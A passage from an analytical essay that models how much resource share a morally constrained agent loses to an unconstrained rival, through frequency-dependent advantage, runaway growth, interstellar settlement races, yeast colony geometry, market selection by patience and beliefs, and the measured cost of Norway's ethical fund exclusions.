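A slower agent may also survive because it benefits from becoming scarce, an example of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes very common, the predators, parasites and competitors that specialise in exploiting it do well, so its advantage shrinks. Rarer species suffer less from these enemies. This is one reason many kinds of plankton live in the same water, even though competition for light and nutrients might be expected to leave only one.

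Honesty could work similarly. In a market full of cheats, people might pay a lot for a partner who keeps promises, but each honest partner could charge less for being honest as honest partners became more common. In politics, weaker parties often join forces against whoever is about to dominate them, and this also slows the leader more as it grows.

A simple equation shows what such an advantage could do. Let s now stand for the constrained agent's share, c for its absolute handicap and b for the strength of the advantage from being rare. The agent's growth rate minus its rival's is

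b(1 − 2s) − c

When the two agents are equally large, neither is rare, so only the handicap remains. As the constrained agent shrinks, the first term becomes positive and offsets the handicap. The share settles where the expression equals zero, at

s = (1 − c/b)/2

With a handicap c of one percentage point and an advantage b of five, the agent's share settles at 40%. If a disaster reduced the share to 1%, the agent would grow 3.9 points a year faster than its rival and would recover. The long-run share depends on the ratio of c to b, so a handicap of 0.1 points with an advantage of 0.5 points also leads to 40%. If c is at least as large as b, the advantage never exceeds the handicap and the share falls to zero.

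Some moral practices instead work better when they are common. Trusting strangers, for example, helps an agent when most of them are trustworthy and is dangerous when few are. For such practices, the first term in the expression changes sign and becomes b(2s − 1). With the same numbers, the constrained agent gains share only if it already holds more than 60%. If it starts with half, it declines, and the decline speeds up as it meets fewer agents like itself. Which pattern applies to honesty may depend on whether honest agents can recognise one another. If they can, they can trade among themselves even when they are a small minority.

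The advantage of being rare disappears if rivals can offer the same thing. For example, an agent that cheats only when nobody is watching may get most of the rewards of honesty, especially where dealings are brief and reputations don't last. The advantage also disappears between agents that don't interact. Two civilisations turning separate galaxies into whatever they value don't need to trade with each other, and neither gains from the other being common. Being rare is dangerous if the larger agent can seize what the smaller one has.

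Even where rarity preserves variety, it needn't preserve moral restraint. A forest can keep hundreds of species for millions of years and still lose any particular one. Restraint can survive this way only if the restraint itself makes an agent useful or hard to exploit when there are few like it. Keeping promises might do that, but it is much harder to see how refusing to harm animals would, unless customers also cared about the animals.

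### Growth that accelerates with size

In most of the cases so far, being small doesn't in itself slow an agent's growth. It does under the accelerating growth in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, where larger economies grow faster. The essay's growth equation is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀). No real economy could get that far, but it might follow the curve for many doublings before something stopped it.

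Suppose the constrained agent starts equal to its rival and grows 1% more slowly than the rival did at the same size. When the rival's output reaches infinity, the constrained agent's output has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. It would reach infinity only 1% later, after 101 years if the rival took 100.

The table shows its share along the way, next to its share under ordinary exponential growth with the same proportional handicap.

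| Rival's expansion | Constrained agent's expansion, accelerating growth | Share, accelerating growth | Share, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.2-fold | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| 100-fold | 50-fold | 33.4% | 48.8% |
| 1,000-fold | 91-fold | 8.3% | 48.3% |
| 1 million-fold | 100-fold | 0.01% | 46.6% |
| 1 billion-fold | 100-fold | 0.00001% | 44.8% |

A finite stock of resources therefore no longer keeps the loss modest, whereas under exponential growth it does for a 1% handicap. A billionfold expansion is more than enough to leave the constrained agent with almost nothing. Reducing the handicap to 0.1% lets the agent grow 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold before the rival pulls far ahead, but this hardly helps if the rival has grown a billionfold.

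The agent's delay is still only 1% of the time taken, and how much it loses depends on when the agents claim resources. Forethought notes that a leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. But if it used its lead to claim the solar system's resources in proportion to its economy while it produced 90% of world output, the temporary lead would become permanent. The constrained agent in the example could recover an equal share if everyone waited another year before dividing up the Sun's energy, but a rival with nearly all the world's industry would have little reason to wait.

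A fixed delay also turns a one-time loss into a growing gap when growth accelerates. In Forethought's example, one country starts with 50% more output than another. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead until output is doubling every two years, the gap will be seven doublings, or a factor of 128. At the same initial growth rate, a 1% lead today is about four months of growth. If output eventually doubled every month, that four-month lead would become a factor of 16, and the laggard would have about 6% of the total.

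Whether growth would accelerate like this depends on how automation affects research. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, better technology leads to more machines, which do more research, but new ideas also become harder to find. They cite an estimate that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology to keep technology improving at the same rate. Under that estimate, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. If machines do the work in both research and production, the models produce runaway growth once capital's share of income exceeds about two thirds. That share is about one third now and would be 95% in their case with full automation, where natural resources receive the other 5%.

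But research might not speed up so much, because some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Runaway growth therefore may not happen, but if it does, it is the case in which a small handicap does the most damage.

### Trade and copying during a runaway

Forethought argues that if two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. A country with 25% couldn't outgrow the other 75% if those countries traded with one another. This gives a constrained agent some safety if it belongs to the larger bloc, and makes exclusion from that bloc much worse than a 1% handicap.

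A leader that cut off trade would also hurt itself, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden break reduces everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output might accept that loss, since it would recover quickly if its economy soon began doubling every year or faster. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually.

Members of such a bloc might oppose excluding others for fear of being excluded later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this fear would always prevent the first exclusion, because a shared ideology or a credible promise could hold the winning group together. A bloc of scrupulous agents might find such promises easier to make.

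Forethought also expects copying to be hard to prevent. American AI companies would gain much from working with factories, workers and raw materials abroad, so other countries might build many of the new robots. Suppliers would also have some bargaining power. Tom Davidson, the essay's author, gives an example in the comments: if the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, could wait six months and deal with the second-place company.

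A commenter replied that copying might be too slow to matter. If progress in the leading country became 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, and that designing a product should be easier with a finished example to study. They came to agree that much depends on how far behind the other countries' AI is. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap during very rapid progress might be too large to overcome by copying, but expected the other countries to get equally good AI once software progress slowed. Those countries could then catch up if industrial growth continued for many more years.

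This disagreement matters because the final gap in the copying equation depends on c/φ, the ratio of the handicap to the rate of copying. With a handicap of 0.1 points a year and copying at 2% a year, the constrained agent ends up 5% behind. If progress and copying both become 100 times faster, neither c/φ nor the final gap changes. If only progress becomes 100 times faster, the handicap rises to 10 points a year and the agent's share falls to about 29% after ten years and eventually towards 0.7%.

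Moral restraint can also affect whether agents that are behind can copy the leader's technology. Forethought observes that excluding other democracies from trade to dominate them would conflict with values that many Americans hold. A leader with such scruples would keep selling its technology and let its rivals catch up. A ruthless leader would be more willing to block sales, so a scrupulous agent that fell behind might no longer be able to copy the technology it needed.

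## How a slower frontier loses territory

Once a civilisation has outgrown its home star, its growth depends on how fast its settlers travel. If they spread in every direction at a steady speed, they occupy a ball whose volume grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years this ball is growing by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003% a year. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is no longer exponential.

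Without competitors, a civilisation that expands 1% more slowly than it could have will always occupy a ball with 99% of the radius and 97% of the volume it would have reached at full speed. But if a rival is expanding nearby and territory goes to whoever arrives first, the same 1% handicap can make it lose almost all of that territory.

### The reachable universe

As Shulman noted, cosmic expansion limits the race by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. This region, the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies.

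The edge of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light year per year. A civilisation without rivals loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or some three galaxies, for each year it waits. It would lose 0.2% by waiting 10 million years and about 20% by waiting a billion years. After roughly 150 billion years it could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including the Milky Way) that gravity holds together. Other groups become isolated at about the same time, and from then on no civilisation can invade another group.

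A spacecraft that travels at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light could. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could settle a thousandth of the volume light could reach. Travelling 1% below light speed would lose about 3% of that volume, roughly as much as waiting 165 million years before setting out.

Ord sees little reason for a lone civilisation to hurry. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by just one part in 5 billion.

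These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted this assumption to within about 10%. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, the reachable universe would have no edge, and even a slightly slower frontier would keep losing territory over an unlimited distance.

### Two civilisations at unequal speeds

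Suppose a constrained civilisation and its rival start expanding at the same moment from points 10 light years apart. The constrained civilisation travels more slowly by a fraction e, and each side keeps whatever it reaches first, which assumes that owners can defend their borders.

In the direction away from its rival, the constrained civilisation has a lead of 10 light years. It loses e light years of this lead for every light year that the rival travels, so the rival catches up after about 10/e light years. In the opposite direction, the two meet about halfway between their homes. If the rival can fly straight through the constrained civilisation's territory, the places that the constrained civilisation reaches first form a ball with a radius of about

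10 ÷ (2e) light years

With a speed handicap of 1%, the radius is 500 light years, a small part of one galaxy. With a handicap of 0.1%, it is 5,000 light years. Shulman estimated a handicap of one trillionth for carrying extra instructions. At that handicap, the radius is 5 trillion light years, about 300 times the radius of the reachable universe, and the two sides split everything almost evenly.

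The constrained civilisation does much better if it can make its rival go round. The rival's settlers then travel along the border at full speed while the border itself moves outwards at the slower speed. By Pythagoras's theorem, they gain ground sideways at √(1 − (1 − e)²) times their own speed. For a 1% handicap this is 14%, far more than the difference between the two speeds. But the distance they have to go round grows as the territory grows, so the border follows a logarithmic spiral, the curve of a nautilus shell:

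angle turned, in radians = √(1/(1 − e)² − 1) × ln(r/r₀)

Here r is the distance from the constrained civilisation's home, and r₀ is the distance at which the spiral begins. When the spiral begins, the rival has already cut off half of all directions.

With a handicap of 1%, the spiral begins about 70 light years from home, and each side of the border turns by 19° for every tenfold increase in distance. The two sides meet at about 4 million light years, beyond the Andromeda galaxy. With a handicap of 0.1%, the spiral begins at about 220 light years, and each side turns by only 6° per tenfold increase. The two sides still haven't met at 16.5 billion light years, and the constrained civilisation holds about 14% of everything within that distance.

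The table applies both calculations to a region 16.5 billion light years in radius.

| Speed handicap | Radius held if the rival can cross | Share if the rival can cross | Share if the rival must go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 5,000 light years | effectively zero | 14% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 light years | effectively zero | 38% |
| One part in 10 billion | no limit within the region | 44% | 50% |
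| One part in a trillion | no limit within the region | 49.9% | 50% |

To keep at least 40% of the territory, the constrained civilisation needs a handicap below about one part in 13,000 if its rival must go round the region it holds, and below about one part in 6 billion if its rival can cross that region. Both limits are far stricter than the limit of about 1% that applies while it grows to the Sun's full output.

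Crossing seems the more realistic assumption, because owners occupy stars and the space between stars is nearly empty. Owners might try to block probes by filling that space with dust. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a small unshielded probe travelling at 99% of light speed. A shell 500 light years in radius, with one such grain per square centimetre, would weigh about twice as much as the Sun. More than a third of probes with a cross-section of one square centimetre would still get through, and the owners would somehow have to keep the dust in place.

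Every distance in this geometry also scales with how far apart the rivals start. A civilisation a billion light years from its rival could be 1% slower and never be surrounded. Rivals in the same solar system might start only a light hour apart. With the same 1% handicap and a rival that can cross its territory, the constrained one would get there first only within about 50 light hours, too short a distance to reach another star. The race is therefore far more dangerous for factions that leave Earth together than for civilisations that evolved separately.

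This result matters less for very small handicaps because arrival times vary by chance. A handicap of a trillionth puts a probe only six days behind after 16.5 billion light years. If both sides' journeys go exactly to plan, it loses to a rival that started a light hour away. But if arrival times on each side vary randomly by about a year, the slower probe still gets there first about 49.5% of the time. A 1% handicap would put the probe more than 160 million years behind, which is too much for such variation to make up.

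All these calculations assume flat space, evenly spread resources, no time spent settling, and a constant speed ratio. If both sides keep accelerating back to constant fractions of light speed, cosmic expansion reduces their reach in the same proportion, so the border keeps its shape on a map of today's galaxies. The constant speed ratio is a much more doubtful assumption, because a civilisation that saw itself falling behind would have millions of years to improve its engines.

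### Starting late

A single delay has a different effect, because a rival that is no faster never gains any further ground. Suppose both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, but the constrained one starts late. Far from home, its share settles at

(1 − delay ÷ light travel time between them) ÷ 2

If the two civilisations are 10 light years apart, a delay of one year leaves the constrained civilisation with 45%, and a delay of five years leaves it with 25%. If it waits more than ten years, the rival's probes arrive before it has sent any of its own, and it keeps almost nothing. Whether the rival can cross the constrained civilisation's territory makes no difference here, because crossing it doesn't let the rival overtake anyone when both travel at the same speed.

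With a rival 10 light years away, a constrained civilisation that delays by a year loses a tenth of the territory it would otherwise have held. That is half a billion times the proportion it would lose if it were alone. To justify the wait, a year's reflection would have to improve its use of the remaining territory by 11%, compared with one part in 5 billion in Ord's calculation.

Waiting can still gain an agent territory if it produces faster probes. A probe that leaves a year late but travels one part in a billion faster catches up after a billion light years, with most of the reachable universe still ahead of it. An agent with scruples might therefore do better to spend an extra year on its engines than to launch early with worse ones, unless its rival is close enough to arrive in the meantime.

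A handicap on economic growth before settlement may also delay its start. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how automated machines might dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power more mining, which would supply material for more collectors, and the planet would be gone in about 31 years. If moral constraints made the work take 1% longer, a civilisation would launch about four months late and still get 48% of the territory against a rival 10 light years away. If the work took 10% longer, it would launch about three years late and get 34%.

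### Competing growth in mathematics and in yeast

Mathematicians have studied a similar race on an infinite grid. In the two-type Richardson model, two infections spread at random from each site to its neighbours. A site that catches one infection never catches the other, so a faster infection has to go round a slower one. Mathematicians conjecture that both can keep growing for ever only if they spread at the same rate. Olle Häggström and Robin Pemantle partly confirmed this in papers from 1998 and 2000.

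A later paper, *The initial configuration is irrelevant for the possibility of mutual unbounded growth* (2015), shows that the infections' starting territories don't affect whether such coexistence is possible, unless one infection already surrounds the other. So if a slower infection has no chance of growing forever from a single site, a large head start can't give it one. But these results concern an infinite grid, and in the reachable universe the race may end long before the slower side runs out of room.

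Korolev, Müller and colleagues tested the geometry with baker's yeast in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012). They grew an ordinary strain, whose mating system slows its growth, alongside a faster-growing mutant that lacks this system, and used fluorescent proteins to tell the two apart. Yeast cells can't move by themselves, and food runs out behind the colony's edge, so nearly all the growth happens at the edge. The interior therefore shows which strain reached each spot first.

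In some experiments Korolev and colleagues placed a mixture of both strains on the dish, and the mutant formed widening wedges at the colony's edge. In others they let two colonies collide. The borders between the strains were straight in colonies that started from a line, logarithmic spirals in round colonies, and arcs of circles between colliding colonies, as the theory predicts. The mutant's estimated speed advantage was 17% from nine collisions and 23% from 24 wedges in round colonies. In liquid, where the strains did not compete for territory, the mutant's growth advantage was 17% to 18%.

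The figure of 23% may be too high. Real colonies thicken as they spread, and Korolev and colleagues suspect that the mutant yeast grew over the top of the ordinary strain, across territory that strain already held. This would have made the mutant's wedges look wider.

A faster yeast strain that can't cross the slower strain's territory needs much longer to take over on a dish than in a test tube. In well-mixed liquid, the slower strain's share shrinks exponentially, but at the edge of a round colony it shrinks only with the logarithm of time. With a 17% advantage, a single wedge of the faster strain would enclose the slower one only after the colony had grown to about 176 times its original radius. A colony that started as a drop three millimetres wide would then have a radius of about 26 centimetres. An ordinary Petri dish is far smaller than that, so the slower strain would still hold part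 of the edge when the dish was full.

Korolev and colleagues also calculate how long the faster of two colliding colonies would take to surround the slower one, but they treat the border as a complete circle. To form that circle, the faster colony would have to pass through ground the slower colony already holds, which their assumptions rule out. If the faster colony goes around that ground instead, the border is a spiral. With a 17% speed advantage, the spiral closes at about 22 times the original distance between the colonies, compared with about six times for the circle.

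Chance matters at these edges too. Korolev and colleagues mixed two equally fast strains in a ratio of 1 to 50 and found that they still separated into distinct sectors. Which lineages gained territory depended on chance events among the few cells at the front. A faster strain can also die out by chance while it is still rare.

An agent's growth handicap may differ from its speed handicap. In Korolev and colleagues' model, a front's speed is proportional to the square root of the product of the growth rate and the rate at which cells spread out. If two strains spread out equally well, one that grows 1% more slowly advances only 0.5% more slowly. Strains can also differ in speed without differing in growth. In *Reduced adhesion between cells and substrate confers selective advantage in bacterial colonies* (2018), two strains of *E. coli* grew equally fast in liquid, but one formed colonies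 that spread faster on a dish.

The yeast experiments are good evidence for the geometry but provide very little evidence about planning agents. A yeast cell can't see that it is about to be surrounded, copy the mutant's advantage or agree to divide the dish. It also can't send offspring directly to the far side, as a civilisation settling space might. The mutant's 17% advantage comes from dropping a mating system, so it can't be used to estimate how much moral restraint would slow a fleet of probes.

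### Which constraints would slow a probe

Armstrong and Sandberg imagine launching probes directly from the solar system to every galaxy within reach. Each probe is accelerated by a fixed launcher, such as a coilgun (a series of electromagnets), and carries a rocket only to slow down on arrival. The part that lands weighs 30 grams and builds everything else from local material. The table gives their estimates for three kinds of rocket. They count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's.

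| Launch speed | Rocket | Mass of each probe | Reach in light years | Galaxies reached | Time needed to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

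The times are based on collectors around the Sun capturing a third of its output. These probes coast between galaxies and lose speed as space expands, so a slow launch reduces the number of galaxies they reach by more than it would if they kept accelerating. Probes launched at 80% of light speed reach 18% as many galaxies as probes launched at 99%, compared with 53% if both kept a constant speed.

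Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates support Shulman's view that carrying moral instructions to follow after arrival would hardly slow a probe. They think the storage for all the data a probe needs, including its AI system and blueprints, might weigh only a few grams.

A civilisation that had less energy because of its scruples wouldn't necessarily travel more slowly. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds very little speed. If a rival's probe travelled at 99% of the speed of light, a probe launched with 1% less energy would be only about 0.018% slower. Over a long enough race, even this difference could be ruinous, because a rival that started 10 light years away and could cross the constrained civilisation's territory would confine it to a ball about 28,000 light years in radius. But the constrained civilisation could make up the difference by collecting energy for 1% longer before launching.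 For the antimatter probes, that is 83 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter against a rival 10 light years away.

Rules that apply at every stop also cause less delay when there are few stops. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that two or three stages would be enough to reach every accessible star, so a year-long search for native life at each stop would add only two or three years, instead of slowing the whole journey by 0.1%. Against an equally fast rival 10 light years away, that delay would leave the constrained civilisation with 35% to 40% of the territory.

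These replies don't help an agent whose principles rule out the fastest technology. Suppose it considers antimatter too dangerous to make and launches fission probes at 50% of light speed, while its rival launches at 99%. If they started 10 light years apart and the rival could cross its territory, the constrained civilisation would hold a ball about 7 light years in radius. Even if the rival had to go around, it would finish encircling that territory about 15 light years from the constrained civilisation's origin.

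An objection to creating expendable minds could similarly lead an agent to expand more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at 99% of light speed, because they expect dust to destroy most of them on the longest journeys. At 80% of light speed, they would need only two. If the AI systems on board had interests that mattered morally, a scrupulous agent might choose the slower speed to avoid creating dozens of minds for one to survive. If a rival launched at 99% and could cross the scrupulous agent's territory, the scrupulous agent would keep a ball about 23 light years in radius.

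An agent that insisted on sending living people would have an even harder time. Ord thinks journeys on this scale would be particularly difficult for them, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect a ship carrying human couples to weigh thousands of tonnes. Even with a payload of 500 tonnes, launching their full set of antimatter probes would take 4,390 years of collected sunlight. The agent could power about 0.2% of those launches in the ten years or so before a rival's first probes arrived. It might do better to send small machines ahead to claim each galaxy and let people follow, unless it also objected to leaving machines in charge for millions of years.

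## Whether secure owners still lose share by spending and investing differently

Even perfect property rights don't fix an agent's share of resources, because owners can still sell. Suppose every star has an owner and nobody can take one by force. An agent that spends more than its stars produce has to sell some of them to cover the difference, and an agent that earns less on its investments than its rivals has less to buy with. Either way, resources pass to its rivals through voluntary trades.

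### How the most patient household ends up with everything

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if some households discount the future more heavily than others, giving less weight to later benefits, society would eventually divide into thrifty people who own all the capital and everyone else, living at subsistence. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this conjecture for a model in which each household has a fixed discount rate and cannot borrow against its future wages.

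While capital is scarce, the return on it is high and even fairly impatient households save. As capital accumulates, diminishing returns push the return down. Once it falls below a household's discount rate, that household would rather spend some of its capital than wait for the interest, so it starts selling to more patient households. The return settles at the discount rate of the most patient household, which is then content to hold what it has. The economy has stopped growing by this point, but everyone else still wants to sell and so keeps losing share.

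Mitra and Sorger prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that an economy of this kind approaches the same steady state wherever it starts. They also prove that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, so the other households' shares reach zero rather than just approaching it.

The households that lose their capital still have their wages. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* points out that the ban on borrowing makes the model's markets incomplete. If impatient households could borrow freely, they would gradually commit their future wages to repaying debt too. Wages would also protect them less in an economy where machines do nearly all the work.

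A simpler case without wages shows how fast this happens. Two agents each own half of all stars, whose total output never changes. Every year, the patient agent spends 2% of its wealth and the impatient one spends 2.1%. The return on owning stars starts at about 2.05%, so the impatient agent sells a few stars each year and the patient one buys them. Whatever the return is, the impatient agent's wealth grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, an absolute handicap that leaves it with 27% of the stars after 1,000 years. It consumes more than the patient agent for the first 49 years.

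The impatient agent could keep its share by never spending more than its stars produce. Many charitable endowments have a rule like this. The rule works for a lasting source of income but not for a stock of fuel, because every use of fuel reduces what is left. An agent whose principles require it to relieve suffering now may also find the rule hard to keep, since each emergency would be a good reason to sell another star.

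### Beliefs matter too, but attitudes to risk may not

Even patient owners could lose their share by making bad bets about the future. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley compared investors who save the same fraction of their wealth, and found that those whose log wealth grows fastest on average gain share from the rest. An investor with perfectly accurate beliefs could therefore still lose share by investing too cautiously or too boldly.

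That conclusion changes when investors choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in any allocation where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, where people can trade claims on resources in every possible future circumstance, produce such allocations. One such claim would be to a unit of energy delivered next century if a particular star explodes.

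The argument takes only a few steps. Agents in a complete market keep trading until no further trade would benefit both sides. At that point the following holds at every time t:

u₁′(c₁) ÷ u₂′(c₂) = constant × (β₂/β₁)^t × (p₂/p₁)

Here u′(c) is the value to an agent of a little more consumption when it already consumes c. The discount factor β is higher for more patient agents, and p is the probability the agent originally assigned to the events that have since happened.

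If both agents have the same beliefs but agent 1 is less patient, the right side grows without limit. Agent 2 can't consume more than the economy's total output, so if output is bounded, the value agent 2 gets from extra consumption can't fall to zero. The value to agent 1 must therefore rise without limit, which in the standard model means that agent 1's consumption falls towards zero. Attitudes to risk affect the shape of u, and so how fast agent 1's consumption falls, but not whether it falls. If the two agents are equally patient and have the same beliefs, the right side stays constant and both keep consuming.

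An agent can lose share by betting on inaccurate beliefs. Suppose two equally patient agents bet on a fair coin, each dividing its stake between heads and tails in proportion to the chances it believes in. Agent 2 knows the coin is fair. If agent 1 thinks heads has a 55% chance, its odds (its share divided by agent 2's) fall by an average of about 0.5% per toss and halve after 138 tosses. If it thinks the chance is 52%, they halve after 866. Small errors do little damage because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

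If one agent believes a fair coin has a 55% chance of heads and another believes it has a 45% chance, they are equally wrong and neither has an advantage on average, but luck still moves their shares a great deal. After 100 tosses the luckier agent typically has around 88% of the total. After 10,000 tosses one of them usually has almost everything, though a long run of luck could reverse their positions. Both survive in the technical sense, because neither agent's share settles at zero. Blume and Easley add in later work that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

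Blume and Easley (2006) also find that the market favours agents who learn from evidence by Bayes's rule and didn't rule out the truth at the start. Among these, it favours those who had fewer possibilities to choose between. Each extra unknown quantity an agent has to estimate typically makes its odds fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so they would fall tenfold between the hundredth observation and the ten-thousandth. Being open-minded about the facts is therefore a handicap, but it fades over time.

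### What this means for moral restraint

A moral constraint that lowers an agent's income, without changing its patience or beliefs, reduces the agent's share but doesn't eliminate it. If honesty reduces an agent's income by a tenth every year, the agent buys fewer claims at the start and consumes less from then on. In an economy of fixed size, competition doesn't make this loss grow over time.

Some constraints do change what the agent knows. An agent that refuses to spy on its rivals or experiment on unwilling subjects may have to bet with poorer information. The theorem doesn't guarantee its share in that case, because less accurate beliefs can reduce it to nothing.

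It also does not protect an agent that refuses to own the most profitable assets. In a complete market everyone can buy the same claims at the same prices, but an agent that refuses some investments on moral grounds gives up part of that freedom. If both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth, any gap in their returns is a growth handicap. So it matters whether a constraint reduces an agent's earnings from its own work or the growth rate of its existing wealth.

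A standing duty to give wealth away can slow an agent's growth, as impatience does. Suppose two agents earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one gives a tenth of that income to the poor. If the giver pays for this by consuming less, it still reinvests as much as its rival and loses no share. If it saves less instead, its wealth grows 0.5 points a year more slowly, which halves the ratio of its wealth to its rival's every 139 years. But when the recipients share the giver's values and invest what they receive, the gifts don't reduce the total resources held by people with those values.

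### When the impatient survive

Real markets are far from complete, and Blume and Easley show that their conclusions can fail in incomplete markets. An agent that can't insure itself against disaster may save extra as a precaution. If its discount rate is 0.1 percentage points above its rival's, saving another 0.1% of its wealth a year is enough to keep its share steady. An agent that greatly overestimates the chance of ruin can even outlast a better-informed rival because it saves more. A scrupulous agent that worries about confiscation might benefit in this way, as long as the confiscation doesn't happen.

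Attitudes to risk matter again in a growing economy, because growth removes the limit on the rival's consumption that the derivation above relied on. Suppose two agents are equally patient and well informed, but extra consumption loses its value twice as fast for the first as for the second. In the standard model, the first agent's consumption then grows half as fast. By the time the second agent's consumption has grown 100-fold, the first's has grown only tenfold, and its share has fallen from half to 9%. If growth stops there, its share stays at 9%.

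This effect could favour some moral agents. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible values the billionth life about as much as the first, so they have a strong reason to save. Someone who wants a comfortable life for a particular community will find extra resources less and less useful. In a growing economy, the first person will gain share from the second, even if both refuse the same profitable acts.

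Newcomers can also keep the most patient from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model a population that grows as agents who own nothing arrive. In some cases Ramsey's outcome still follows, but in others less patient agents also hold capital permanently. Existing fortunes are spread over an ever-larger population, and new arrivals of every type save. A set of values that keeps attracting newcomers might therefore retain a positive share even if each old fortune devoted to it declines relative to those of more patient owners.

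Patience may depend on wealth. The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that if it doesn't, then at a constant interest rate households divide into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey avoided this result in 1984 by assuming that people become less patient as they consume more, so the richer household starts to save less before it owns everything.

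The equation for the advantage of being rare describes a simple case in which agents become less patient as their share grows. Suppose one agent's discount rate is 0.1 points higher than its rival's when they are equally rich, and each agent's rate rises by 0.1 points for every ten percentage points of share it gains. Their rates are then equal when the less patient agent has 45% of the wealth, and its share stays there. But rich households today usually save more of their income than poor ones do. If wealth makes people more patient, the leader's advantage widens instead.

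### How slowly markets select

Even when selection must eventually eliminate an agent, it may take a very long time. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, models investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows. Each investor has a survival index that depends on their patience, their attitude to risk and the accuracy of their beliefs, and only the investor with the lowest index survives. When all investors have the same preferences, those with mistaken beliefs must eventually lose everything, but in Yan's calibrations this process is "excessively slow". Slight differences in preferences can also allow an investor who remains badly mistaken to dominate the market.

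In the coin bets, with one toss a year, the agent who believes in a 55% chance of heads falls behind its accurate rival by about 0.5% a year. If it also spends 0.6 percentage points less of its wealth each year than the rival does, its wealth grows about 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rival's, and it gains share despite its error.

Investment returns often differ by much more than a moral handicap of 0.1 percentage points. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues (2020) examined 12 years of Norwegian tax records and found that people earn very different returns on their wealth, even within the same asset class, and that the differences tend to persist. A lasting gap of one percentage point halves the lower-return investor's wealth relative to the other's in 69 years, while a 0.1-point handicap takes ten times as long. Luck and skill will therefore affect most individual fortunes much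 sooner than moral restraint does. They matter less to the total share of everyone with the same values, because good and bad results roughly cancel out in a large group unless the group's values make its members better or worse at investing.

Fagereng and colleagues also found that wealthier people earn higher returns. If that holds for moral agents and their rivals, a fixed proportional gap in wealth can turn into a growing one. Suppose an agent with twice another's wealth earns 0.1 percentage points more a year, and the gap in returns is proportional to the gap in the logarithms of their wealth. An agent that starts 10% smaller than its rival then falls from 47% of their combined wealth to 39% after 1,000 years and 13% after 2,000. Part of the wealthier agent's advantage may come from fixed costs, such as research and advice, that stop mattering once both are very rich.

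### What ethical exclusions cost Norway

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a rare case in which a moral handicap has been measured. The fund invests the country's oil revenue abroad. It excludes some companies for what they make, such as tobacco or certain weapons, and others for their conduct, such as corruption or human rights abuses. Its manager has compared the fund's benchmark share index with and without these exclusions.

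IPE, an investment magazine, reported the results for 2006 to 2016, and Portfolio Adviser reported those up to 2017. Kattrup (2019), in *Norges Bank*, quotes the fund's figures up to 2018. All effects in the table are in percentage points of cumulative return.

| Period | Exclusions for products | Exclusions for conduct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2016 | −1.9 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| 2006–2017 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
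| 2006–2018 | −1.8 | +0.7 | −1.1 |

Over the whole period to 2018, refusing certain products lowered the return by 0.07 points a year, while refusing companies for their conduct raised it by 0.03. If the combined handicap of 0.04 points a year lasted, the fund's odds against an otherwise identical investor with no exclusions would halve in about 1,700 years. If the two started with equal wealth, the fund would have 40% of their combined wealth after 1,000 years and 1.8% after 10,000. These figures apply only to the fund's shares, which made up 71% of the fund at the end of 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025*. At that proportion, halving the whole fund's odds would take about 2,400 years.

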